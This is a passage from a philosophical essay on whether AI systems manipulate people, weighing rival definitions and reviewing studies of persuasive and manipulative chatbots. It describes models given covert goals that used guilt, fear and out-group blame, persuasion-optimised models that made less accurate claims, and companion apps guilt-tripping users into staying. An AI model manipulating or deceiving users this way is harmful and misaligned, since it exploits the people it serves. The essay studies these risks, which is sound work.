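The word "endorse" matters too. Suppose a chatbot advises a patient to get a second opinion before an operation. If she had already seen all the evidence, she might not bother to get one. But she would approve of her less informed self getting one, so the advice isn't manipulative.

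For beliefs, we can put numbers on the definition. Suppose a reader initially gives a claim a probability of 0.5, but would give it 0.7 in semi-ideal conditions. The difference is 0.2.

| Her belief after the statement | Distance from 0.7 | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | Yes |

The statement that takes her to 0.95 pushes her in the right direction but much too far. By this measure, a statement could take her as high as 0.9 without being deceptive.

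For more complicated questions, Tarsney suggests a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using this measure can change whether a statement counts as deceptive even in the simple case, because it gives more weight to unwarranted certainty. If a statement moves the reader's belief to 0.88, the simple distance from her semi-ideal belief falls from 0.2 to 0.18, so the statement isn't deceptive by that measure, but the divergence rises from about 0.08 to about 0.11, which makes the statement deceptive by the other.

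Choices don't have distances in the same way, so Tarsney uses a ranking. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make someone choose an option that her informed self would consider worse for her, in her actual circumstances, than the one she would have chosen without it. The expectant mother would have turned down the £90 warranty, but buys it after hearing about the flooded kitchen. Her informed self would rather she hadn't, so the message is manipulative, even though she believes nothing false.

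Suppose instead that she was about to buy the warranty, and the assistant dissuaded her with lurid but true stories about warranty firms that refuse to pay. Her informed self would be pleased, so on Tarsney's definition the stories aren't manipulative. Tarsney accepts judging influences by their outcome rather than their process, and he points out that people can reasonably follow trustworthy advice without deliberating. But on his definition, no amount of frightening, flattering or nagging by a chatbot would count as manipulation, provided people ended up with choices they would endorse. Many people would call that well-meant manipulation, like Amélie's.

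Tom-Felix Berger objects that behavioural definitions include simple systems with no strategy. Tarsney can accept this, because a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

A more serious problem is that semi-ideal conditions include only public information. Suppose a company's unpublished tests show that its pill is harmful, while everything on the public record suggests that it is safe. The company's chatbot tells customers that the pill is safe. This moves them towards what they would believe after reading the whole public record, so the claim isn't deceptive on this definition, although the company knows it is false. A definition that referred to what somebody knew would count it as deceptive. The benchmark could be expanded to include whatever the developer and deployer know, but then outsiders could no longer apply it.

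### Bad luck and the cost of measuring

An honest statement can mislead someone through bad luck. If a chatbot correctly tells a tourist that a museum is free on Sundays and he misreads this as Saturdays, he ends up with a new false belief. But under the definitions, a statement is deceptive only if it *tends* to lead people astray, so his mistake doesn't make the statement deceptive if most readers come away better informed.

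But bad luck can happen regularly. Suppose a vaccine has a side effect that strikes one person in a million, and most people who hear about it are too frightened to be vaccinated, although they would endorse vaccination after studying the evidence. If someone asks a chatbot about side effects and it answers truthfully, the answer tends to lead people away from the choice they would endorse. By this definition the answer is manipulative, whereas saying nothing wouldn't have been.

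This is uncomfortable for Tarsney, because concealing the side effects of vaccines is one of his own examples of the paternalism he wants to avoid. His best reply draws on his proposed remedy of giving people more information. The chatbot could say how rare the side effect is and how it compares with the risks of the disease, which would bring most readers closer to the choice they would endorse. But the definition by itself doesn't favour this fuller answer over silence.

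He could add that the label carries no blame. He thinks AI should meet stricter standards than people do, partly because it can send personal messages to millions of people at once. He uses "misleading" to cover both deception and manipulation. But under this definition, a chatbot that wrongly tells people there is a seahorse emoji deceives them. The definition doesn't separate honest errors from false statements that training rewarded, and the two need different fixes.

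Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, distinguishes deception from error by requiring that the false beliefs a system causes serve its own goals. He compares systems that meet this minimum requirement on five dimensions: skilfulness, learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and situational awareness. This gives developers more detail, but it requires assumptions about a system's goals that Tarsney wants to avoid.

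Testing a system directly against this benchmark would also take a lot of work. Researchers would have to compare what people believe or choose before reading its output, after reading it, and in something close to semi-ideal conditions, for many people and many topics. Tarsney reckons that testing even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies can cheaply produce any number of variants.

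Tarsney therefore proposes *defensive systems*, AI systems trained to spot misleading statements and add context to them. Developers could reward a defensive system for comments that move people towards the conclusions others reached after long inquiry, and would then need the expensive measurements only once for each generation of AI. He also expects defenders to have a natural advantage, because it is usually easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it, and because liars have to keep their stories consistent.

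This is a reasonable answer to the problem of cost, though it replaces a measurement with a prediction of its result. There may also be nothing definite to measure. Nobody can read every public document about an election for mayor, so someone has to choose which ones the voter reads and in what order. If one order would lead her to favour the mayor and another the challenger, it isn't clear which way a statement would have to push her to count as misleading. This problem hardly matters for a question like how often washing machines break down, but it could matter a lot for whether the lonely user should stay up for another half an hour.

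### The test cases

The three definitions agree about the mud and disagree about almost everything else.

| Case | Explanatory condition | Indifference view | Tarsney's definition of "manipulative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | No | No | No: it isn't a statement |
| Voter, fair version | No | Yes | No |
| Voter, lopsided version | No, unless leaving facts out bypasses reason | Yes | Yes |
| Fraudster's texts | Yes | Yes | Probably |
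| Cancellation page | For some customers | Yes | Only if it also covers designs |
| Assistant and lonely users | Yes, if guilt won their approval | Yes | Yes, if they would endorse going to bed |

The fraudster's texts are only "probably" manipulative on Tarsney's definition because no public record shows that the mother's child is safe at home. The public record does contain plenty of warnings about this kind of fraud, and a mother who had read them and had time to think would probably ring her child before paying. But a lie about a purely private matter, such as what someone's late father said about him, might have no public evidence against it.

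Tarsney defines only manipulative statements, but the cancellation page works mainly through its screens, forms and telephone hours. We could extend his definition to anything that moves people away from the choices they would endorse, but it would then include the mud, which he excludes only by limiting the definition to language. A version for designs would therefore also need something like the explanatory condition.

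The extended definition would also have to specify whether the nuisance of cancelling is part of the customer's circumstances. If it is, a customer who faces £150 worth of trouble to save £120 should keep her subscription, and her informed self would agree. The more exhausting page would then not count as manipulative, just as it didn't on the mistake account. The indifference view avoids this problem because the page's function is to keep customers paying, however exhausting it is.

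### Speaking loosely

Someone unconvinced by all three definitions could say that machines don't literally manipulate anyone. We often talk loosely about machines, for example when we say that a phone thinks it is in Paris. Sven Nyholm (2022) suggests that we might likewise speak of AI systems *as if* they manipulate, or call their influence "manipulation-like". This lets us keep the ordinary word for people we can blame, such as Iago, and we don't have to decide whether the assistant has intentions.

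But we still have to explain why the assistant's influence is "manipulation-like" and the mud's isn't. A natural answer would be that the assistant's behaviour, unlike the mud, exists because of its effect on people, which is the explanatory condition again. If Nyholm gave this answer, he and Pepp and colleagues would agree about which systems to worry about and disagree only about what to call them.

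The choice of word could still have consequences. A company might find it easier to dismiss a complaint that its product does something "manipulation-like", and a rule against manipulation might not cover what the product does. These are reasons to care what we call such influences, but they don't show that the influences are literally manipulation.

### Choosing a concept for a purpose

Perhaps we should choose the most useful meaning for "manipulation" rather than try to discover what the word already means, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. Klenk distinguishes two standards for judging a definition. On the narrow standard, a definition is good if it covers every case of manipulation and nothing else. On the broad standard, the moral and practical effects of using the definition also count. He doesn't decide between them.

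The choice of definition can have considerable effects. A shop that defines manipulation as hidden influence will add a notice to its cancellation page, while one that defines it as pressure will let customers cancel with a single click. Klenk adds that there may be moral reasons to call certain applications manipulative, since this could bring them under public scrutiny.

Tarsney chose his definitions to give people standards they can apply to AI without settling what it believes or intends. He is willing to include behaviour that we wouldn't ordinarily call deceptive or manipulative in a human.

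The obvious objection to defining manipulation without intention is that it changes the subject. People who ask whether a chatbot manipulates them want to know whether it is doing to them something like what Iago did to Othello. Answering "yes" under a new definition doesn't answer that question. We could also choose a definition that makes the answer "no", and the chatbot's effect on them would be the same.

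One reply is that a concept can change without changing the subject. People used to call whales fish, until biologists taught them not to. The biologists were still talking about fish, because they kept most of the clear cases and made the concept better at grouping similar animals, which is what people already used it for. People developed the word "manipulation" to describe human beings, in whom a talent for exploiting others usually comes with a wish to do so. Software can have the talent without the wish, so ordinary usage may not settle what to say about it. Extending the word to software needn't change the subject, as long as the word still applies to Iago and not to the mud.

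This reply works better for some definitions than for others. Pepp and colleagues stay fairly close to the ordinary concept of manipulation. The indifference view is further from it if it includes dance bands and people in suits. Tarsney's definitions are furthest, because they count honest mistakes as manipulation but exclude frightening people into choices they would endorse. These definitions are easier to defend as a standard for what AI systems write than as an account of what manipulation is.

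Ordinary usage can't fully settle what counts as manipulation either. Klenk imagines an AI system that changes its users' views about manipulation until they accept being tricked and secretly influenced as legitimate persuasion. The users would no longer say that the system manipulates them, but we shouldn't conclude that it had stopped. His example also suggests a risk in choosing concepts by their purpose, because people have different purposes. The shop would prefer a definition that excludes its cancellation page, and could truthfully say that this definition served its needs. So anyone who chooses a concept of manipulation this way has to ask whether it also serves the customers who are trying to cancel.

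## AI as an effective ally of people who manipulate

An AI system is an *effective ally* of people who manipulate if it makes their attempts succeed more often, cost less or take less skill, without sharing their aim. A chatbot can help the fraudster who texts parents, for example, whether or not it can itself manipulate anyone. Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation* similarly describes manipulation as a form of influence that AI makes more effective and more widely applicable. Ienca's *On Artificial Intelligence and Manipulation* (2023) adds that AI can make influence subtler and more automated.

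An ally in this sense does more than a passive tool, because it can notice an opportunity to help the manipulator and take it, but unlike an accomplice it doesn't share the manipulator's goal. In *Othello*, the handkerchief is a passive tool. Roderigo is an accomplice, because he also wants Cassio disgraced and starts the brawl that gets Cassio dismissed. Iago's wife Emilia comes closest to an ally. She finds the handkerchief and gives it to Iago, who has often asked her to steal it, but she doesn't know his plan and exposes him when she learns of it.

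A chatbot may have no aims, so it isn't much like Emilia as a person. But it can make some of the choices a plan depends on, including which means to use.

### Is the manipulator always a human?

People often say that AI is only a tool, so the real manipulator is whoever uses it, and in many cases they are right. Nobody thinks the mother's phone deceived her, and if the fraudster tells a chatbot exactly what to write, it seems odd to accuse the chatbot.

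The conclusion that the manipulator is *always* a human assumes that whatever people do with a tool is entirely their own doing. That is true of a hammer because it lands where the carpenter aims it. For other tools, we can ask whose choice would have had to be different for the target to get a different message. If a fraudster typed the text himself, the choice was his. A shop manager who uses software to pick the cancellation page could have switched it off, but he never chose the exhausting page over any other. The software selected that page because its design made the most customers give up.

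A defender could reply that a poacher who sets a snare has caught the rabbit, even though he didn't choose which one. But the poacher knows what snares do. The manager is more like a landowner who tells a fixer to get him planning permission and says he doesn't want to know how. If the fixer bribes an official, the landowner bears much of the blame, but the fixer did the bribing. When software takes the fixer's place, it isn't clear who did the manipulating.

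In their post for Cardiff University, Pepp and colleagues say that the algorithm manipulated the customers, although they expect the companies that run such algorithms to take precautions. One could also say that the manager and the software manipulated customers together, since he supplied the aim and it supplied the means. We speak this way about people who agree on a plan, as when one thief distracts a tourist while another takes the wallet, but the manager and his software had no such agreement.

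Klenk distinguishes AI as a tool for manipulation from AI as the source of it. He suggests that designers can define manipulation by a person's intentions as long as that person is giving the instructions. That definition no longer works once a system learns for itself what persuades people and writes its own messages.

### Who chooses the means

The table shows who makes each decision in the three test cases. The fraudster appears three times because he can leave more or fewer decisions to the chatbot.

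| Case | Who wants an effect on the target? | Who chooses the method? | Who writes the words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster has a chatbot correct his spelling | The fraudster | The fraudster | The fraudster, mostly |
| He asks for texts from a stranded child | The fraudster | The fraudster | The chatbot |
| He asks it to get money out of parents | The fraudster | The chatbot | The chatbot |
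| Cancellation page | The manager, who wants renewals | The software | The software, from ready-made parts |
| Assistant and lonely users | The company, which wants people to like the assistant | Training | The assistant |

In the third row, the fraudster has left the method to the chatbot. But he knows that strangers don't send money at once unless someone misleads or frightens them, so he intends some trick as well as the payment, even if he doesn't know which trick the chatbot will use.

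We can't infer this about the manager, although he left just as much to his software. A business can get customers to renew honestly, for example by offering something they want to keep, so wanting renewals doesn't commit him to tricking or exhausting anyone. The company behind the assistant intended even less, since it had no particular aim for lonely users.

So how much of a person's intention to manipulate remains depends partly on whether the goal can be reached honestly. When it can't, we can infer the intention from the goal, however little the person said about the method. But someone whose goal could be reached honestly can sincerely say that they wanted only an ordinary result.

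### When the model gets only a goal

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, comes close to testing what happens when a person lets an AI choose the methods. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India considered a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. About a third read cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, for at least five exchanges.

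In both chat groups, the model had a covert goal of moving the participant towards one side. The researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques in one group, while in the other they specified no techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or make anything up. The first setup resembles a user choosing the chatbot's method, and the second resembles a user stating only a goal, although a fraudster wouldn't add the warning about honesty.

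The researchers define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's capacity to reason, and they distinguish two kinds of harm. *Process harm* comes from the attempt itself, which fails to respect the target's capacity to deliberate even if the manipulation fails. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the target's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is bad for them.

They estimated process harm by counting how many of the model's replies contained at least one of eight techniques:

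- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- raising doubts about the people and institutions around someone
- raising doubts about someone's own perception

A language model counted the manipulative techniques, but only in the policy conversations, where the researchers had checked it against human judgments. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the tested model was given only the goal.

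As the outcome, the researchers measured whether people changed their minds. The table gives the percentage of participants who switched to the side that the cards or the chatbot argued for, calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with only a goal | Chatbot with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
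| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, both chatbots changed significantly more minds than the cards did, and the small differences between the two chatbots could be due to chance. On health, only the chatbot instructed to manipulate did better than the cards.

On policy, the instructions more than tripled the share of manipulative replies but hardly changed how many people switched sides. This supports the idea that AI lets people influence others with less skill, since someone who knew nothing about manipulative techniques would have done about as well. It also suggests that these techniques weren't what changed most people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while maligning an out-group and raising doubts about institutions were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed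 to guilt when people were already resisting.

Effects on behaviour were smaller. After reading the cards, 34% of participants in the policy experiments were willing to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% after the two kinds of chat. Donations rose from 12% to about 15%, but the increase could be due to chance.

The list of techniques also lacks an important one, selective omission. Everyone in the study got one-sided information, including those who read the cards. The campaign chatbot that told a voter forty accurate facts could omit everything that favoured the other candidate and still score zero. The figure of 8.8% may therefore understate how often the model manipulated people, at least on accounts that count such one-sided selection of facts as manipulation.

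### A model that refuses

Unlike a typewriter, which works equally well on any subject, the chatbot did worse on health. With only a goal, it scored 2.8 out of 5 for how knowledgeable it seemed about health, compared with 4.3 for policy. The researchers suggest this may be because its built-in safeguards made it keep more closely to the information it was given.

Most chatbots can also refuse a request, so it is misleading to call them neutral tools. A chatbot may be neutral in that it gains nothing from the fraud, but if its developer has trained it to write sales emails but not fraudulent texts, it doesn't serve everyone's purposes equally.

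For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) told chatbots from four companies to argue for one side of a political issue. In the first of their two experiments, the chatbots never refused. This isn't necessarily a fault, because people are entitled to argue about politics and to get help doing so. But a campaign that wanted to mislead voters could have made the same request.

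A model can also weaken the effect of a manipulative instruction without refusing it. In the *CogManip* benchmark, researchers gave two models extra instructions to push users towards a certain choice, keep them talking or make them more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 then used dependency and emotional blackmail more, and the simulated users resisted it less. With GPT-5.4, similar instructions barely changed how well the simulated users resisted. A manipulator's success could therefore depend a great deal on which model they pick.

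Refusal works best when the goal can't be achieved honestly, because the request itself is then suspicious. Even then, the fraudster can lie about what the texts are for, and the chatbot may help him unknowingly, as Emilia helped Iago. Refusal is of little use against the shop's software or the flattering assistant, because "sell more subscriptions" and "write replies that people like" are reasonable requests, and a model that refused them would be useless to honest businesses. The model would instead have to recognise and reject particular manipulative methods.

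### What a manipulator needs

Manipulators generally need some mixture of knowledge of the target, time, fluency and concealment. Iago knows Othello well, has plenty of time alone with him, speaks persuasively and hides what he is doing behind a reputation for honesty. AI supplies some of these four things better than others.

Fluency is the easiest thing for AI to give a manipulator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises several experiments that compared AI with people. In one, with 8,221 participants, propaganda written by AI raised agreement by 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. In another, with 25,982 participants, AI messages about policy moved opinions by 9 points and human messages by 8. Someone who writes badly can now use AI to produce propaganda about as effective as a professional's.

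Conversations persuade people more than messages do, but they take time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and at least a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so a human campaigner could hold about fifty in a working day, while software can hold thousands at once.

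Chen and colleagues compared such conversations with what campaigns already use. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 14. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. But if running a chatbot costs almost nothing, a campaign may not care that the conversation takes longer.

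Knowing about the target helped less than many people feared. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. This increased the effect by 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising the messages added more than 1 point. Bengio and colleagues cite other studies in which personalisation added about 3 points. Personal knowledge may matter more outside politics, since a fraudster who knows the name of someone's child has an obvious advantage.

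Knowledge of what works on people in general was more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Nobody had to know why the chosen replies worked. The researchers chose the issue and the side but left the system to choose the reply, much as the shop's software chose the cancellation page.

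AI can also help manipulators hide what they are doing. In Google DeepMind's study, participants rated the policy chatbot that had only a covert goal an average of 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, and 3.6 for making their own best decision its main priority, although it was not. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias.

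Suspicion reduces the effect, as the studies of chatbots with hidden incentives also suggested. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which persuaded them less if they had first read that it was biased against their party. But ChatGPT was arguing for views that most academic economists share, so the warning probably made people less receptive to good information. Labelling text as AI-generated doesn't seem to reduce manipulation on its own, according to Bengio and colleagues.

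None of this helps a manipulator reach people. Bengio and colleagues point out that reaching people often costs more than writing the message, and that there is little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective in the real world. Only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated. The fraudster still needs parents' phone numbers. The shop and the company behind the assistant already have customers, so AI may help them more than it helps him.

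AI can help a fraudster even if each attempt becomes less persuasive. Suppose he writes careful texts to 50 parents a day and 2% of them pay, which is one parent a day. With a chatbot, he sends clumsier texts to 5,000 parents a day and 0.1% of them pay, which is five. He now gets five times as many payments, but an experiment that measured the effect of each text would find the chatbot only one-twentieth as persuasive as he is.

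### Getting people to act

Most manipulators want people to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act, using 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive conversation raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about something neutral.

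The conversations that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies in the second experiment. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques as the conversation went on, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. That was only 2.5 points more than the best single technique, but leaving the choice to the model clearly didn't reduce signing.

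Facts worked worst, but the chatbots didn't necessarily get their signatures by manipulation. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition. Someone who agrees with a petition but never gets round to signing it may be a little weak-willed, and one of the techniques, helping people plan when and how they would act, could correct that. On Noggle's account, this would be the opposite of manipulation, because the chatbot would be removing a mistake. Other techniques, such as asking for a small commitment and then a larger one, look more like pressure. We can't tell from the signatures alone whether people signed because they cared about the cause or because it had become awkward to refuse.

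*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) comes closest to the case of the lonely user. In the study, a language model chatted with characters on six popular companion apps and then said goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases, the character replied with an emotional tactic to delay the user's departure, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

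In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, chatbot replies meant to keep people from leaving increased their activity after saying goodbye by up to fourteen times. The increase may be less dramatic than it sounds, because most people do little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed out of curiosity, or because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The same tactics made people more likely to say that they would give up the app and complain about it to others. So a chatbot could be effective at helping a company keep users in a conversation and still cause the company to lose them later.

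De Freitas and colleagues point out that companion apps earn more when people stay longer, and they suspect that companies build in these tactics. But the audit recorded only the replies. A designer may have told the characters to keep users from leaving, or training may have favoured replies that did so. The lonely user would see the same message either way, although people and software would have played very different parts in producing it.

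### Persuasion or manipulation, laboratory or life

Nearly all these experiments measure how much people changed their minds, which people can do for good reasons. Bengio and colleagues mention one in which conversations with AI reduced 2,190 people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months. A chatbot that is good at this may also be good at persuading people to believe conspiracy theories.

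The best evidence that some of the influence was manipulation comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The instruction that persuaded best was to rely on information, and it led one model to make more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. But this doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people, because the number of claims may have mattered more.

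How much of the 9-point effect counts as manipulation also depends on the definition, and could be nearly all of it or hardly any. The system picked the most persuasive of twelve replies regardless of whether that reply gave people a good reason, so on Klenk's indifference view it was manipulating people even when it sent them accurate facts. On the trickery account, only the misleading replies were manipulation.

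Knowing what people would have concluded from a fair discussion would help in judging a chatbot's influence. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's views change after talking to a chatbot with how they changed in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens learned about an issue and discussed it before answering again. This is close to Tarsney's idea of comparing people with their better-informed selves. If a chatbot moves people the same way as the poll did, that is some evidence that its influence is legitimate, though it could still have used flattery. There are also no such polls for personal decisions, such as whether the lonely user should go to bed.

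Experiments may overstate what AI can do outside them. Researchers paid people to take part, so the chatbots got more attention than most messages do. In Google DeepMind's study, participants couldn't leave the browser window to look anything up, because the charities were fictitious. In ordinary life, people hear from rival campaigns and have more to lose if they are wrong about their own savings.

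In other ways, experiments may understate how effectively AI can manipulate people. No participant had spent a year confiding in the chatbot, and researchers can't ethically try to harm vulnerable people. Results also varied by country. In Google DeepMind's study, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an effect measured in Britain may be a poor guide to the effect in India.

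### Judging manipulation from text

To find out how often AI manipulates people, researchers usually have to decide which messages are manipulative. This is difficult because, as Klenk noted, "You promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Similarly, a companion app's message "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" could be a trick to keep someone talking, but people also say it when they have just remembered something.

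Even Google DeepMind's list of techniques depends on facts outside the text. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so a judge must know how great the danger is to apply the definition. The definition of maligning an out-group likewise depends on whether the blame is unfair.

*CogManip* tested thirteen models in 1,000 conversations each with a simulated user. A language model scored them on fifteen manipulative strategies, and it saw each model's written reasoning as well as the conversation text. This seems a sensible response to Klenk's point, because the reasoning may show why the model wrote a particular sentence.

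But the benchmark also supplies the motive the judge is looking for. Each model gets a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and before every reply it has to write down how it will pursue the goal next. The judge's instructions say that even "one extra empathetic sentence" can count as manipulation if the model planned it, and that the judge shouldn't give a score of zero lightly. Suppose a user describes a terrible week, and the model plans to show understanding and replies, "That sounds exhausting." The judge could score this as manipulation, although a good nurse might plan to say the same thing.

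Human raters agreed with the judge only moderately, with a correlation of 0.459 even after the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person scored. The judge's scores therefore account for roughly a fifth of the variation in the human scores (0.459² ≈ 0.21).

*CogManip* also reports a correlation of −0.89 between how manipulative a model was and how well users resisted it. This is weaker evidence that the strategies work than it appears, because the same judge gave both scores and may have rated users as less resistant when it rated the model as more manipulative. The simulated users, unlike real ones, were also instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the model touched on one of their weaknesses.

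Simulated users may also change how models behave. Google DeepMind's researchers replaced people with simulated users, and the share of replies containing manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only a goal.

Comparing one model under different instructions is more informative, because the judge's scoring tendencies stay the same. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect users' autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependency and for emotional blackmail each fell by more than a point on a 0-to-10 scale.

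Testers could also run the same conversation many times with a hidden goal and many times without one. If "That sounds exhausting" appears equally often either way, the goal doesn't explain it, but if it appears only when the model has something to sell, the sympathy is probably there to help the sale. The lonely user can't run this test, because she sees only one reply and can't know what the assistant would have written if her approval hadn't mattered.

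## What is wrong with manipulation that nobody intended, and who answers for it

Suppose the lonely user learns from a journalist's report why the assistant sounded hurt when she said "good night", and that nobody at the company had planned it. She may still feel she has a complaint, but she could mean either that something bad happened to her or that someone wronged her. Something bad can happen to a person without anyone wronging them, as when a hailstorm flattens a farmer's crop.

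Philosophers have explained what is wrong with manipulation in several ways, mostly with people like Iago in mind. Some explanations are based on what happens to the target, and these should apply whether or not anyone intended it. Others are based on the manipulator's attitude, so they apply only when someone has that attitude.

### Harm and mistakes

The most obvious thing wrong with unintended manipulation is the harm it does, which doesn't depend on intention. If a cancellation page manipulates a customer into paying £120 for another year of a subscription she no longer uses, she loses that money whether a manager or a piece of software designed the page.

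But harm can't be the whole explanation. If a car hits the superstitious woman who stepped into the road to avoid a streak of mud, the mud hasn't wronged her. And manipulation can leave people better off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardly anyone thinks that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because that would mean well-meant manipulation is never even slightly wrong.

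*Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) gives a broader reason, based on welfare. Manipulation replaces the choices of the person whose life is affected, who probably knows most about it, with those of outsiders who know less. This argument applies to manipulation by software at least as well as to manipulation by people. The assistant has the lonely user's messages, but they may not mention that she has to get up at five, and its score does not depend on how she feels in the morning.

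On Robert Noggle's mistake account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This explanation also covers unintended manipulation, since a mistake is no better for having an accidental cause. One objection is that people often experience manipulation as a violation, but they don't feel violated when they misread a timetable. Klenk imagines that Desdemona really was unfaithful. Othello's belief would then be true, but he could still complain about how he came to it. Noggle could reply that Othello made a mistake in treating the planted handkerchief as evidence, but Othello would presumably resent Iago more than he regretted the mistake.

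This objection seems weaker when nobody intended the manipulation. If the lonely user learns that no one was trying to keep her up, some of her resentment should fade. But she still lost sleep because she felt guilty about hurting something that wasn't hurt. The mistake account describes this quite well, so it may explain what is bad about unintended manipulation better than it explains what is bad about Iago's.

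### Losing control of one's own choices

Many people would say instead that manipulation undermines autonomy, the ability to run one's own life by one's own values. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate has relatively little to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulators don't take away their targets' choices, and usually rely on the target to choose. She also denies that an autonomous person would always reject manipulation, because it is common in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which often involves a good deal of manipulation. Someone might, for instance, wait a day before answering a message to avoid seeming too keen.

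Defenders of autonomy can reply that autonomy requires more than making a choice. People with false beliefs can still choose, but they are less able to get what they care about. The lonely user may value her friends and her job more than another hour of chat, but still choose the chat because the assistant has given her a false impression. That is a loss of autonomy in a fairly ordinary sense, whether or not anyone intended it.

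As for love, defenders can say that manipulation an autonomous person would accept isn't wrongful. Lovers can also manipulate each other. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that chatbots influence what people come to want without this reciprocity. For example, a lonely user can't make the assistant anxious by waiting a day to reply.

However, some people use "autonomy" to mean not being under another person's control. Philosophers of free will discuss a similar idea using more drastic cases, such as someone reprogramming most of another person's mind. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, examine views on which a person is less free and responsible because they are subject to another agent's will. On such views, a machine with no will of its own couldn't take away this kind of freedom, though a person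 using the machine might.

De Marco and Cyr note the usual problem for these views, which is a case where a natural force takes the manipulator's place. If a blow to the head changed someone's values exactly as a manipulator would have, it is hard to see why she would be freer than if someone had manipulated her. That suggests the lonely user's freedom doesn't depend much on what the company intended. Losing some freedom to a person may still be worse than losing it to an accident, but then we are judging the person as well as the loss of freedom.

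### Being used

Claudia Mills explains what is wrong with manipulation in terms of how manipulators see their targets. They are interested in reasons, she writes, "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This is close to Immanuel Kant's principle that we mustn't treat people merely as means. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators exploit their targets' agency for their own ends.

Software trained on a score closely fits the first part of this description, because it will use anything that raises the score. But Kant's principle is about how agents should treat one another, and it isn't clear that the assistant is the kind of thing that could follow or break it. Renzo's explanation also requires someone with ends to serve. Even if the assistant has a functional intention to win approval, it doesn't gain from a lonely woman's evening as Iago gains from Othello's rage.

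We could look for a person instead. If the shop's manager told the software company that he wanted more renewals and didn't care how, he arranged for his customers' decisions to serve his purposes, and they can complain that he used them. If he honestly thought the software would make the shop more pleasant to use, he profited from their frustration, but it seems a stretch to say he used them.

Marcia Baron's explanation, that manipulativeness is a vice, also requires a person who has the vice. Part of it, in words that Cohen quotes, is impatience with other people over "the nuisance of having to treat them as rational". Software isn't impatient, but a product manager who says "don't ask the customers what they want, just test what works" shows something like this impatience, even before anyone knows what the tests will find. The vice would be in how the manager treats people generally, not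 in any decision about the cancellation page.

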